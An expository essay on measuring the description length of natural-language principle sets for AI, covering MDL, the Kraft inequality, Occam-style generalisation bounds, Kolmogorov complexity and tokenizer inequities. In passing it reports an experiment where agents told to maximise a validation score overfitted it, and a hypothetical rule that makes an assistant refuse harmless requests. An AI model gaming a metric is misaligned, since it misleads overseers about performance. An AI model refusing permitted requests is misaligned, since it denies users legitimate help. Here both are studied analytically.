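# Choosing a Description Language for Measuring the Length of Natural-Language Principles

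## What it means to give a principle a length

Developers steer AI systems partly with written guidance. A language model may read an instruction such as "choose the more polite answer" before it replies, or a second model may apply that instruction when it grades the first one's replies during training. A *principle set* is one or more such natural-language rules, meant to determine how an AI system should act. Some people who write principle sets, or who use software to learn them from examples, prefer short ones because a short set that fits the known cases can't have been tailored to them very much.

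Learning theory usually measures length in bits, each a single 0 or 1. Measuring a set of principles this way requires a *code*, or description language, which assigns every possible set its own string of bits. The number of bits in a set's string is its *description length*. This length depends on the code, so one set can be longer than another under one code and shorter under a different code.

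Applying a written rule to a case requires an *interpreter*, the person or model that reads the principle set and gives *verdicts*. A verdict is a judgment on a single case, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

### How a long list goes wrong

Suppose a team has collected 100 cases with their verdicts and wants a principle set that leads an interpreter to the same verdicts. A list of 100 rules, each describing one case closely enough to identify it and then stating its verdict, will always succeed on those cases but be useless for a new one. This is the most extreme form of *overfitting*, in which a close match to the collected cases goes with worse results on new ones.

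Statisticians usually illustrate the problem with curves. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points on a graph, provided no two are directly above each other. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, such a curve follows the random noise in the data and typically misses a second batch of points from the same source by a wide margin. A simpler curve that slightly misses the first batch fits the second better.

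Written instructions go wrong in a similar way. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that improve a prompt (the instructions a model reads before each question) by having a language model review the mistakes made with it and rewrite it. The prompts tend to grow, and the additions tend to be narrow fixes. For an object-counting task, their example of a broad rule is to list the items one by one before giving a total. Their example of a narrow rule is "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits."

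They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school arithmetic, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects and on other arithmetic problems. On one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, the prompts from an optimiser called REVOLVE scored lower on all six test sets than a plain request to reason step by step. On five-object deduction, they scored 43.4%, compared with 57.0% for the plain request. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the same optimiser beat the plain request by about 17 points on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects.

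Fu and colleagues penalise a prompt by its length in tokens (words or parts of words) multiplied by the narrowness of its rules, so a long prompt made of broad rules receives a small penalty. They treat this product as an ideal because nobody can directly measure how broadly a rule applies, and their method lets a prompt grow where the task needs it. The method's prompts scored up to 11.8 points higher than those of an older optimiser, TextGrad, but this gain does not show that brevity alone helps, because the method works against both length and narrowness.

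In a milder case, *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of searching for prompts. On a task of labelling items in financial text, the most elaborate search had the highest accuracy on the training cases, but the simplest did best on the held-out ones, at 77.5% against 76.5%. With 441 test items, that is a difference of four or five answers, which is weak evidence alone, but it does show that the ranking can change on new cases. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to small samples, because error on a small sample may be an unreliable estimate of error on other cases.

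In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, small factors aside, a prompt's performance on a collection of cases carries over to new ones only if the cases outnumber the prompt's tokens. They also found that if a model cannot do a long task unaided, a very short prompt will probably not enable it to, because a short prompt has little effect on the later part of a long output. A verdict is a word or two, so this second result matters less for principle sets than for, say, instructions on writing a report.

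### Compressing judgments into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest attempt to learn a short set of principles from judgments. In ordinary Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a "constitution"), and a model uses it to give feedback on answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead starts with pairs of answers, each marked with the one an annotator preferred, and looks for the constitution of at most n principles that best lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices.

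Their procedure has five steps. A language model looks at the pairs one at a time and proposes principles that would explain each choice. A clustering program groups proposals that mean nearly the same thing, and the procedure keeps one at random from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". Finally, the procedure drops principles that do not help or are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and keeps the top n.

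Both the 10% floor and the cap guard against memorising. Findeis and colleagues describe a small cap, n, as strong regularisation, meaning a penalty or limit that reduces overfitting. On a test collection they built from three known rules, results improved as n rose from 1 to 3 to 5, then levelled off. A cap below three was too small to cover all the rules, and a cap of exactly three required the procedure to find all of them without a mistake.

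The compression loses information, and it has no single right answer because quite different constitutions can reproduce a collection of preferences equally well. The result also depends on the model that interprets the constitution. In one experiment, the researchers reversed every preference in a standard collection, learned constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed preferences 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. With the same constitutions, the choices of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, matched only 39% of the time.

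### Paying for the rules and for their mistakes

A cap on the number of principles says nothing about how much each of them contains. One "principle" could run to a page. Counting in bits closes that gap, and it also allows a trade between the length of a principle set and its accuracy. The standard way to make the trade is the minimum description length principle, which Grünwald states in its simplest form as a sum to minimise:

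L(H) + L(D | H)

Here H is the hypothesis, a principle set, and D is the data, the verdicts. L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the principle set, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the verdicts for somebody who already has the principle set and the cases. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same sum as a form of Occam's razor, in which a more complex hypothesis is justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds.

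For example, listing 100 yes-or-no verdicts takes 100 bits. Suppose one set of principles takes 30 bits and leads the interpreter to the right verdict in 98 cases. The corrections must give the number of errors, which takes 7 bits because it can be anything from 0 to 100, and identify the two wrong cases, which takes 13 bits because there are 4,950 possible pairs. The total is 50 bits. Suppose a second set takes 60 bits and leads to no errors. It still needs 7 bits to report zero errors, so its total is 67 bits, and the first set is the better choice despite its two errors. Writing a rule for every case saves nothing over listing the verdicts, because each rule has to describe the case as well as state the verdict.

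The figures 30 and 60 determine the outcome of the comparison, but so far nothing justifies them. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of the simple method, because the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure could become arbitrary. The arbitrariness is limited, though, because no code can make every hypothesis short.

### A code for four principles

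In a world with only four principles, the sender and the receiver both hold the table below, and the sender identifies a principle by transmitting its codeword.

| Principle | Equal code | Uneven code | 2^−L under the uneven code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 00 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Keep promises | 01 | 10 | 1/4 |
| Obey the law | 10 | 110 | 1/8 |
| Protect privacy | 11 | 111 | 1/8 |

The codewords only point to entries in a table that both sides already have, so they contain none of the English. The equal code uses two bits for every principle. The uneven code uses one bit for "Tell the truth" and three for each of the last two principles.

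A code that gives one principle a single bit and the other three two bits each, such as 0, 10, 11 and 01, becomes ambiguous when the sender transmits two principles in a row. A receiver of 010 cannot tell whether it means 0 followed by 10, or 01 followed by 0. A *prefix code* prevents this by requiring that no codeword be the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one codeword stops, without commas or spaces. Both codes in the table meet this requirement, but the code above does not, because 01 begins with 0.

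Under that rule short codewords are expensive. Once 0 is a codeword, nothing else may begin with 0, so a single item has used up half of all possible strings. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter, and in general a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^−L. The shares cannot overlap, so they cannot add up to more than the whole:

2^−L₁ + 2^−L₂ + 2^−L₃ + … ≤ 1

This is the *Kraft inequality*. The uneven code's sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, the maximum allowed. The hoped-for code, with lengths 1, 2, 2 and 2, exceeds it with a sum of 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4.

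Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) constructs such a code by sorting the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each length L, cutting an interval of size 2^−L from the line between 0 and 1. The intervals adjoin, starting at 0. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, they start at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. In binary, these points are 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111, and the digits after the point are the codewords of the uneven code.

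Real principle sets are unlimited in number, and the inequality also holds for infinite lists. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises one consequence, which is that short descriptions are scarce. At most 2^k items can have a length of k bits or less, because each takes up a share of at least 2^−k. Whatever the code, no more than 1,024 principle sets can be ten bits long or shorter. *Length guarantees* are theorems that use this scarcity to limit the error on new cases to the error on known cases plus a term that grows with description length.

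### Length as probability

The numbers in the last column of the table are positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. More generally, we can turn any prefix code into probabilities by giving a principle set of length L the probability P = 2^−L. The Kraft inequality ensures that these add up to at most 1, and if the total is less than 1, some probability is left unassigned. We can also start with probabilities and give each principle set a length of −log₂ P bits, rounded up to a whole number. The inequality then guarantees that a prefix code with those lengths exists. Rounding adds less than one bit to each length.

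A description length is therefore a *prior*, a probability assigned to each principle set before anyone sees the cases. Each extra bit halves that probability, so a set ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable, and a set twenty bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. The equal code corresponds to a prior that gives every set the same probability.

Which code is shorter on average depends on how often each principle comes up. If the four principles came up with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the uneven code would average 1.75 bits and the equal code 2. If all four came up equally often, the uneven code would average 2.25 bits and the equal code would still average 2.

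Accounts differ on whether using a prior of this sort implies a belief that the right principles are probably short. Yang and colleagues describe shorter descriptions as more plausible before the data arrive. Grünwald denies that the method assumes simple models are more likely to be true, and defends the preference for them as a learning strategy that can work even where the world is complicated. The arithmetic is the same on either view, and whoever picks the code decides which principle sets start out favored.

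### Two principle sets

Consider two principle sets, constructed for comparison.

**Set A:** "Do not help anyone harm others. Treat people with respect."

**Set B:** "Do not give instructions for making weapons, unless the user asks about history."

Suppose a team's interpreter reproduces all of its collected verdicts from either set. Those verdicts might mostly concern requests about weapons, some of them from students of medieval siege warfare. The sets would still differ on other requests. For example, Set A bears on a request for help finding a former partner who has moved away to escape the person asking, and Set B doesn't mention anything similar. The team can't use the collected verdicts to choose between the sets, so if it prefers the shorter of two equally good fits, it has to know which set is shorter.

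The toy table can't establish whether Set A or Set B is shorter, because the result depends on which codeword each set is given. In a table with two other principle sets, if Set A has the codeword 0 and Set B has 10, Set A is one bit shorter and twice as probable. Swapping the two codewords makes Set B the shorter and more probable one. Both tables are valid prefix codes, but nobody would defend either as a measure of English guidance. Word count, the number of rules and exceptions, and compressed file size are all more defensible measures.

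## Why a length guarantee depends on a code fixed in advance

The main argument for preferring the shorter of two principle sets that fit equally well goes back to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987). *Occam's Razor* proved that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with some observations is also a fast method for learning, meaning that the hypothesis it finds will probably make few errors on new observations from the same source. Later versions of the result limit each hypothesis's error by an amount that depends on its description length. Each condition on the guarantee comes from a particular step in the short proof.

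### A principle set written before the cases

Suppose a team writes a principle set before collecting any cases. The set's *true error* is the probability that the interpreter, reading that set, gives the wrong verdict on a new case. Its *observed error* is the proportion of wrong verdicts on the n cases the team then collects. If those cases are independent random draws from the same source as new cases, the observed error behaves like the proportion of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the observed error falls below the true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

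Let δ be the probability of being misled that the team will accept. If we set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 500 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin on the right is 0.055. A set that leads to the wrong verdict on 4% of the cases therefore has a true error of at most 9.5%, whatever its length, unless the draw of cases was one of the unlucky 5%.

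Length starts to matter when the team uses the cases to choose a set of principles. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be picked. Similarly, a principle set that is no better than guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no cases right. Among 1,000 such sets, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%, if their mistakes are unrelated.

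### Dividing the risk among all principle sets

The remedy is a margin wide enough to hold for every possible principle set at the same time. The proof uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Seldin treats δ as a budget, which the team can divide unevenly among the sets. A set of length L receives the share 2^−L δ. When we put that share in place of δ in the formula above, the margin for the set becomes

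√(ln(2^L/δ) / 2n) = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The probability that this margin is too narrow for that particular set is at most 2^−L δ. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^−L add up to at most 1 over all sets, so the probability that the margin is too narrow for any set at all is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every principle set satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

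The length guarantee covers whichever set of principles a search selects, however many drafts the team tried, because it covers every set the search could have returned.

Yang and colleagues, in their work on recursive language models, prove a stronger guarantee for a set that makes no mistakes on the collected cases. A set with true error q gets all n cases right with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). Dividing δ in the same way bounds the true error by (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, without the square root.

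### The price of a twenty-token principle

The margin depends heavily on the code. Take a principle of 20 tokens, with 500 cases and δ = 0.05. A uniform code over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens uses log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits per token, so the principle takes 312 bits. A code with shorter codewords for common words and predictable continuations would take only 60 bits, at an assumed average of 3 bits per token.

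| Code | Length | Margin with 500 cases | Cases needed for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 50,000 tokens | 312 bits | 0.47 | about 11,000 |
| Assumed 3 bits per token | 60 bits | 0.21 | about 2,200 |

Under the uniform code, a principle that reproduces all 500 verdicts could still have a true error as high as 47%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The formula for sets without mistakes lowers the limit to 44% under the uniform code and 9% under the shorter one. All of these limits are correct for the same principle and interpreter, so a wide margin may only mean that the code is wasteful.

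Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) explain in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that a uniform code is wasteful because it reserves as much room for a random string of tokens as for a sensible prompt, although people and models write prompts from a much smaller range than all possible token strings. They suggest using a language model's probabilities instead, but leave open how to construct suitable ones for the prompts they study.

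The 312-bit figure also assumes that the principle is known in advance to have exactly 20 tokens. If it may have any number up to 20, Bertran and colleagues' formula adds the bits for one more token, for a total of 328. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a more general conversion, which turns any code into a prefix code by adding 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to a codeword of L bits, or about 18 bits here. With either correction, the margin is 0.48.

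### Changing the code after seeing the verdicts

Suppose the team has seen the verdicts, tried thousands of draft sets of principles and found a winner. Somebody then proposes a new code that gives the winner the codeword 0 and puts a 1 in front of every other set's old codeword. This is a valid prefix code. The winner is now one bit long, and the formula yields a margin of 0.06.

That margin guarantees nothing. If the 500 verdicts were coin tosses, every principle set would have a true error of 50%. A list that describes each case and states its verdict would still have an observed error of zero, and if the team then gave it a one-bit codeword, the formula would limit its true error to 6%. Under a code fixed before the tosses, a set that matches all of them would almost certainly be long. At most 2^490 sets can have codewords of 490 bits or fewer, so these sets can match fewer than one in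 a thousand of the 2^500 possible patterns of verdicts. At 490 bits the margin is 0.59, which allows for a true error of 50%.

The proof fails at the step that divides δ among the sets. The team would have given the one-bit codeword to whichever set won, so the proof must allot δ/2 to every set that could have won. With 1,000 possible winners, the total is 500δ. For δ = 0.05 that is 25, which is useless as a bound because a probability can never exceed 1.

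The shares can be arbitrary, as Seldin emphasises, provided they do not depend on the sample. A company could decide, before it collects any cases, to give its existing ten-page policy a one-bit codeword. The policy would then have a valid margin of 0.06, but the codeword for every other set would be at least one bit longer.

Few teams would invent a one-bit codeword for a favorite, but a team could do something similar less obviously. It might switch to a tokenizer that happens to suit the winner, decide that headings don't count, or coin a short name for a pattern it noticed in the verdicts.

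### Paying for a choice of codes

A team that can't choose one code in advance can fix a list of codes instead. If it writes down eight codes before it sees the verdicts, it may later describe each principle set with whichever code gives the shortest description, as long as it adds 3 bits to identify the code. A 3-bit label followed by a codeword is a codeword in a larger prefix code, so the Kraft inequality still holds and the same proof applies. In general, choosing among m codes adds log₂ m bits.

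Identifying which code was used adds few bits. If the twenty-token principle takes 60 bits under the best of the eight codes, a 3-bit label brings its full length to 63 bits and raises the margin from 0.211 to 0.216. With a list of a million codes, the label would take only 20 bits and raise the margin to 0.24. The list can also be infinite if later entries get longer labels. Seldin suggests giving item number i a share of 1/(i(i+1)), so the first code's label would take 1 bit and the eighth's about 6.2.

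The same accounting works for feedback. Suppose the people drafting principles never see the cases and learn only whether each draft beat the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues count the possible histories of such feedback. With 50 attempts, about 14 million histories can lead to a seventh improvement, which corresponds to about 24 bits. In their example with 5,000 cases, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first attempt to 4.7 at the seventh improvement. The text could run to ten pages and still not need measuring, because the verdicts could influence it only through this feedback.

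A team with cases to spare can also avoid the question of length, for example by writing its principles using 250 of the 500 cases and testing the finished set once on the other 250. The formula for a set written beforehand then applies, with a margin of 0.077, much narrower than the 0.21 for a 60-bit principle. But if the team revises the set in response to the test and tests it again on the same cases, the formula no longer applies. Seldin warns that people easily lose count of such reuse when several groups work on one public dataset and publish their best results, because the count has to include everyone's attempts. The length guarantee is therefore most useful when cases are too scarce to set aside, or when the team has already used them all.

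### The same interpreter throughout

The proof treats each principle set as a fixed way of giving verdicts. Bertran and colleagues make this explicit by requiring a fixed *decoder*, a procedure that turns each description into a hypothesis without consulting the cases used to test that hypothesis. For principle sets, the decoder is the interpreter and everything else that affects its verdicts, including the model version, any surrounding instructions and the method for turning a reply into "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The interpreter may be partly random, as long as the randomness is independent of the cases.

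If the team changes the interpreter, the observed error may no longer apply. Findeis and colleagues' constitutions, for example, worked much better with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a team could not bound GPT-3.5-Turbo's error by adding a margin to the error observed with GPT-4o. If a team tries four interpreters and keeps the one with the best results, the choice counts as 2 bits, just as a choice among four codes would.

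A more serious problem arises if the interpreter learns from the collected verdicts, for example if a team fine-tunes it on them or includes some of the cases as examples in its instructions. Information about the verdicts then reaches the interpreter without passing through the principle set. A two-word principle could appear to work perfectly because the interpreter has memorised the answers, and the number of bits in those two words would not measure how much it had memorised.

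### Why hard cases need separate treatment

Teams often collect hard cases on purpose, such as requests that reviewers disagreed about or that an earlier draft handled badly. This is reasonable because easy cases may teach the team very little. However, the error on these hard cases only estimates the error on other cases selected in the same way, and the principles will also face ordinary requests.

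For example, suppose 2% of real requests are hard in the team's sense and the interpreter gives the wrong verdict on 10% of those. If the team has no data on the other 98%, the overall error could be anything from 0.2% to 98.2%. A preference for short sets can lead the team to choose one that handles hard cases but fails on easy ones. Suppose every collected case concerns weapons. "Refuse requests about weapons unless they concern history" and "Refuse requests unless they concern history" then lead to the same verdicts on all of them. The team would choose the second rule because it is shorter, and its assistant would then refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

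Yang and colleagues found a similar failure in language models that solve nested problems, where the answer to one part feeds into another. A model that sees all the previous working can learn to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training. Its guarantee for new problems from the training source is nearly as good as that of a model that sees only the current part. But its accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the restricted model remained accurate on much longer ones. The guarantee does not apply to these longer problems because they fall outside the training source.

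Collected cases may also depend on each other. If a team writes 50 scenarios and makes ten variants of each, it has 500 cases but only 50 independent draws. For a 60-bit principle, the margin calculated from 50 is 0.67, compared with 0.21 from 500. The principles themselves can also change the source of the cases. Seldin gives the example of a system that predicts congestion on a network. If operators reroute traffic according to its predictions, the predictions become wrong. Users who learn which requests an assistant refuses may likewise rephrase them.

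A team can use hard cases to write its principles and a random sample of real requests to estimate the overall error. If hard cases make up 2% of requests, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten, so a team that wants a guarantee for hard cases should define a large pool of them and sample from it at random.

### Scarcity and simplicity

The proof does not require a short principle set to be simple in any ordinary sense. Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the guarantee comes from the scarcity of short strings. As an example, he numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of cases, n. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but there are only about n / ln n of them, so one that fits every case has a strong guarantee. Similarly, a team could limit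 itself to eight elaborate constitutions, each hundreds of pages long, and identify the winner with 3 bits.

A disadvantage of a narrow search is that all eight constitutions may be bad. The margin would then be small, but the observed error would be large. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified preference for simplicity on this basis. Simpler classes of hypotheses have better guarantees, but these are relative to the class, so prior knowledge about which classes contain good hypotheses should limit how far anyone pushes for simplicity.

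Recent experiments suggest that strategies with short descriptions often do well on new cases. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models, using a validation set to compare their attempts. Another agent compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation set tried to rebuild the model from the prompt. Across eight datasets, models rebuilt from the 32-token prompts largely matched the original performance. The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, and these false gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt. This is good evidence that compressing a machine-learning strategy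 into a short prompt filters out overfitting. Principles about conduct might compress less well, since a few tokens of technical shorthand can identify a standard machine-learning method that any capable agent already knows.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculated the code length needed to transmit an image classifier's training labels in blocks, encoding each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. They then subtracted the code length of all the labels under the final network. They proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on the trained network's description length, and that this description length yields a guarantee. On two standard image collections, the difference had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test error.

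These results don't imply that a long description is a sign of overfitting. *Requential Coding* (2026) shows that weak compression methods can make larger language models appear more complex, even though larger models generalise better and a stronger method can compress them further. The length of the twenty-token principle also depends on the code, since it takes 312 bits under one code and 60 under another.

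### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The best-known candidate for a natural code that nobody has to choose is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text and then stops. One of Grünwald's examples is a 10,000-bit sequence made of 2,500 repetitions of 0001. A one-line program can print it, whereas the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses is almost certain to be about as long as the list of results.

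The length still depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The constant depends on the two languages but not on the text.

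The proof works by translation. A translator written in language A can run any program written in language B. Putting it in front of the shortest B program that prints x gives an A program that prints x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the opposite inequality, and c is the length of the longer translator. The combined program also has to mark where the translator ends and the original program begins. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) does this by numbering all the languages and starting each program with e zeros and a 1, where e is the number of its language. The translation then adds e + 1 bits, whatever the text.

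*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the constant bounding the difference between description lengths in LISP and Python may be large, but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. Principles are seldom that long. Kolmogorov, in a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, expected reasonable choices of language to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A few hundred bits make almost no difference to the complexity of *War and Peace*, his example, but they could exceed the length of a twenty-token principle.

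Suppose the principle takes 60 bits in one language and 360 in another. The invariance theorem allows this if c is at least 300. With 500 cases, the margins would be 0.21 and 0.50. With 100,000 cases, they would be 0.015 and 0.036, so the choice of language would matter much less, but few teams have that many cases with verdicts.

The constant can also change which of two texts has the shorter description. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to reverse any such ranking by copying an existing language and changing it so that a very short program prints the text that used to need the longer one. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences, because for any given sequence some machine makes it as simple as possible. Choosing such a machine after seeing the verdicts is the same mistake as giving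 the winner a one-bit codeword.

Even with an agreed language, no program can find the shortest program for every text, so in general a team could only report an upper limit on the complexity of its principles. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, extended the theory to Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that codes exist for these networks that, as the networks' resources grow, compress any dataset as well as any other code, up to a constant. They note that this constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex.

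Grünwald has another answer to the objection that description length is arbitrary. The refined form of his method encodes the data using a whole family of hypotheses, instead of assigning a codeword to each one, and adds a length penalty that increases with how many different patterns of data the family can fit. He illustrates this with Stevens' and Fechner's formulas, which relate perceived brightness to the intensity of light and have two adjustable numbers each. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula, Stevens' fitted better in 67% of the trials because it is more flexible. The refined method therefore gives Stevens' formula a larger penalty, although counting adjustable numbers would give both the same one.

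This removes the arbitrary choice when there are finitely many families of formulas and they meet certain mathematical conditions. Grünwald cautions that other situations require extensions of the method, which may again require codes for individual hypotheses. English rules are not sorted into such families, so a team that wants a length guarantee for them must choose its own code before seeing the verdicts.

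## Counting words and tokens

A team can fix a measure of length before it sees any verdicts by choosing a unit to count. Set A from the earlier comparison, on harm and respect, has 10 words and 58 characters. Set B, on weapons and history, has 13 words and 80 characters. Set A is shorter on both counts, and the gap is wide enough that most ways of counting would give the same order. The choice of unit matters more when two sets are close in length, use technical vocabulary or are in different languages.

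People who work with language models usually count tokens, because models process text in tokens and companies charge by them.

### Where a tokenizer's vocabulary comes from

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Developers usually build this list by byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. The vocabulary starts as a list of single characters. The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring symbols inside the words of a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developer chooses how many merges to make.

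Suppose a training text contains "harm" ten times, "farm" four times and "hard" three times. The most frequent pair is "a" and "r", with 17 occurrences, so the first merge creates "ar". The second creates "arm", with 14 occurrences, and the third creates "harm", with 10. "Harm" is now one token, while "farm" is two, "f" and "arm". If the text came from an agricultural newspaper and contained "farm" ten times and "harm" four times, three merges would make "farm" one token and leave "harm" as two.

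Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested this dependence with real text by training tokenizers that differed only in how much of their training text was French. A French translation took 81–83% more tokens than the English version when the training text contained no French, and 17% more when 25% of it was French.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily produce fewer tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens under Llama 3.3 and nine under Qwen3, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary. Ovcharov attributes the difference to Qwen3 having fewer entries for Ukrainian word parts.

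The amount of training text only partly explains why some languages need more tokens than others. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language. Even with equal amounts of text and vocabularies of equal size, the number of tokens for the same content varied widely across 97 languages. This is partly because most tokenizers never merge across a space, and some languages use more spaces than others. Allowing such merges reduced the differences.

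### Cost and description length

The token count is the right number for working out the price of a prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the tokens in the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. The previous version's tokenizer split the prompt into 5,039 tokens, and the new one split it into 7,335. Anthropic, which develops Claude, kept the price at $5 per million input tokens, so the standard charge for reading the prompt once rose from about 2.5 cents to 3.7 cents. The text was identical, so the 46% increase in tokens doesn't measure how complicated the instructions are.

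A token count measures price better than it measures computing work. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-as-a-Utility* that the work behind a token depends on the model, the length of the context and how many requests the machine is serving. In their simulations, a flat charge per token mispriced customers' use of resources by a factor of 7.4.

To use a token count as a description length, a team has to decide how many bits each token takes. A uniform code, like the one that gave the twenty-token principle 312 bits, uses the same number for every token and so treats all tokens as equally probable. A frequent word such as "the" then takes as many bits as a rare fragment of a chemical name.

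The number of bits per token also depends on vocabulary size. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists 50,257 entries for GPT-2's tokenizer and 262,145 for Gemma 3's, which correspond to 15.6 and 18.0 bits per token under a uniform code. Gubler found that modern tokenizers fit less than 10% more English into each token than GPT-2's does. Since each Gemma 3 token takes 15% more bits, the same English text has fewer tokens under Gemma 3 but a longer description.

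A uniform code is wasteful, but it can still give informative guarantees. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) obtained such guarantees for automatically optimized prompts without favoring any token string. It obtained tighter guarantees by using a language model's probabilities, an approach that needs separate treatment.

A text can also have more than one token count. If a tokenizer has the entries "harm", "h" and "arm", it can represent "harm" as one token or two. Tokenizers follow fixed rules and normally encode a text in only one way, but a model that is writing can produce either version. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that models often generate the same output as different token sequences, particularly in languages other than English. If a model drafts a principle, the number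 of tokens billed may therefore differ from the count from tokenizing the finished text. A uniform code also wastes bits, because it reserves a separate codeword for each token sequence that represents the same text.

### The Universal Declaration in 31 languages

Translations make the differences between tokenizers easy to see. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, itself a list of principles, in 31 languages with seven tokenizers. Each figure below is the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English version under the same tokenizer, for three languages and four tokenizers.

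| Language | cl100k (OpenAI, 2023) | Qwen 2.5 (2024) | DeepSeek (2024) | o200k (OpenAI, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Vietnamese | 4.45 | 1.47 | 4.07 | 3.56 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

The Chinese version of the Declaration has fewer tokens than the English one under the Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek tokenizers, but more under o200k. A team with the same principles in both languages would get opposite answers about which version is shorter, depending on the tokenizer. The Amharic version takes about 6.8 times as many tokens as the English one under o200k, although the two are supposed to have the same content.

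All seven tokenizers date from 2023 and 2024, though OpenAI's GPT-5 models still use o200k. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, and declares this as a conflict of interest. Since the texts and tokenizers are public, anyone can repeat the counts. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found a similar ratio of 7.4 for Amharic under o200k, using different translated sentences and comparing tokens per word instead of total tokens.

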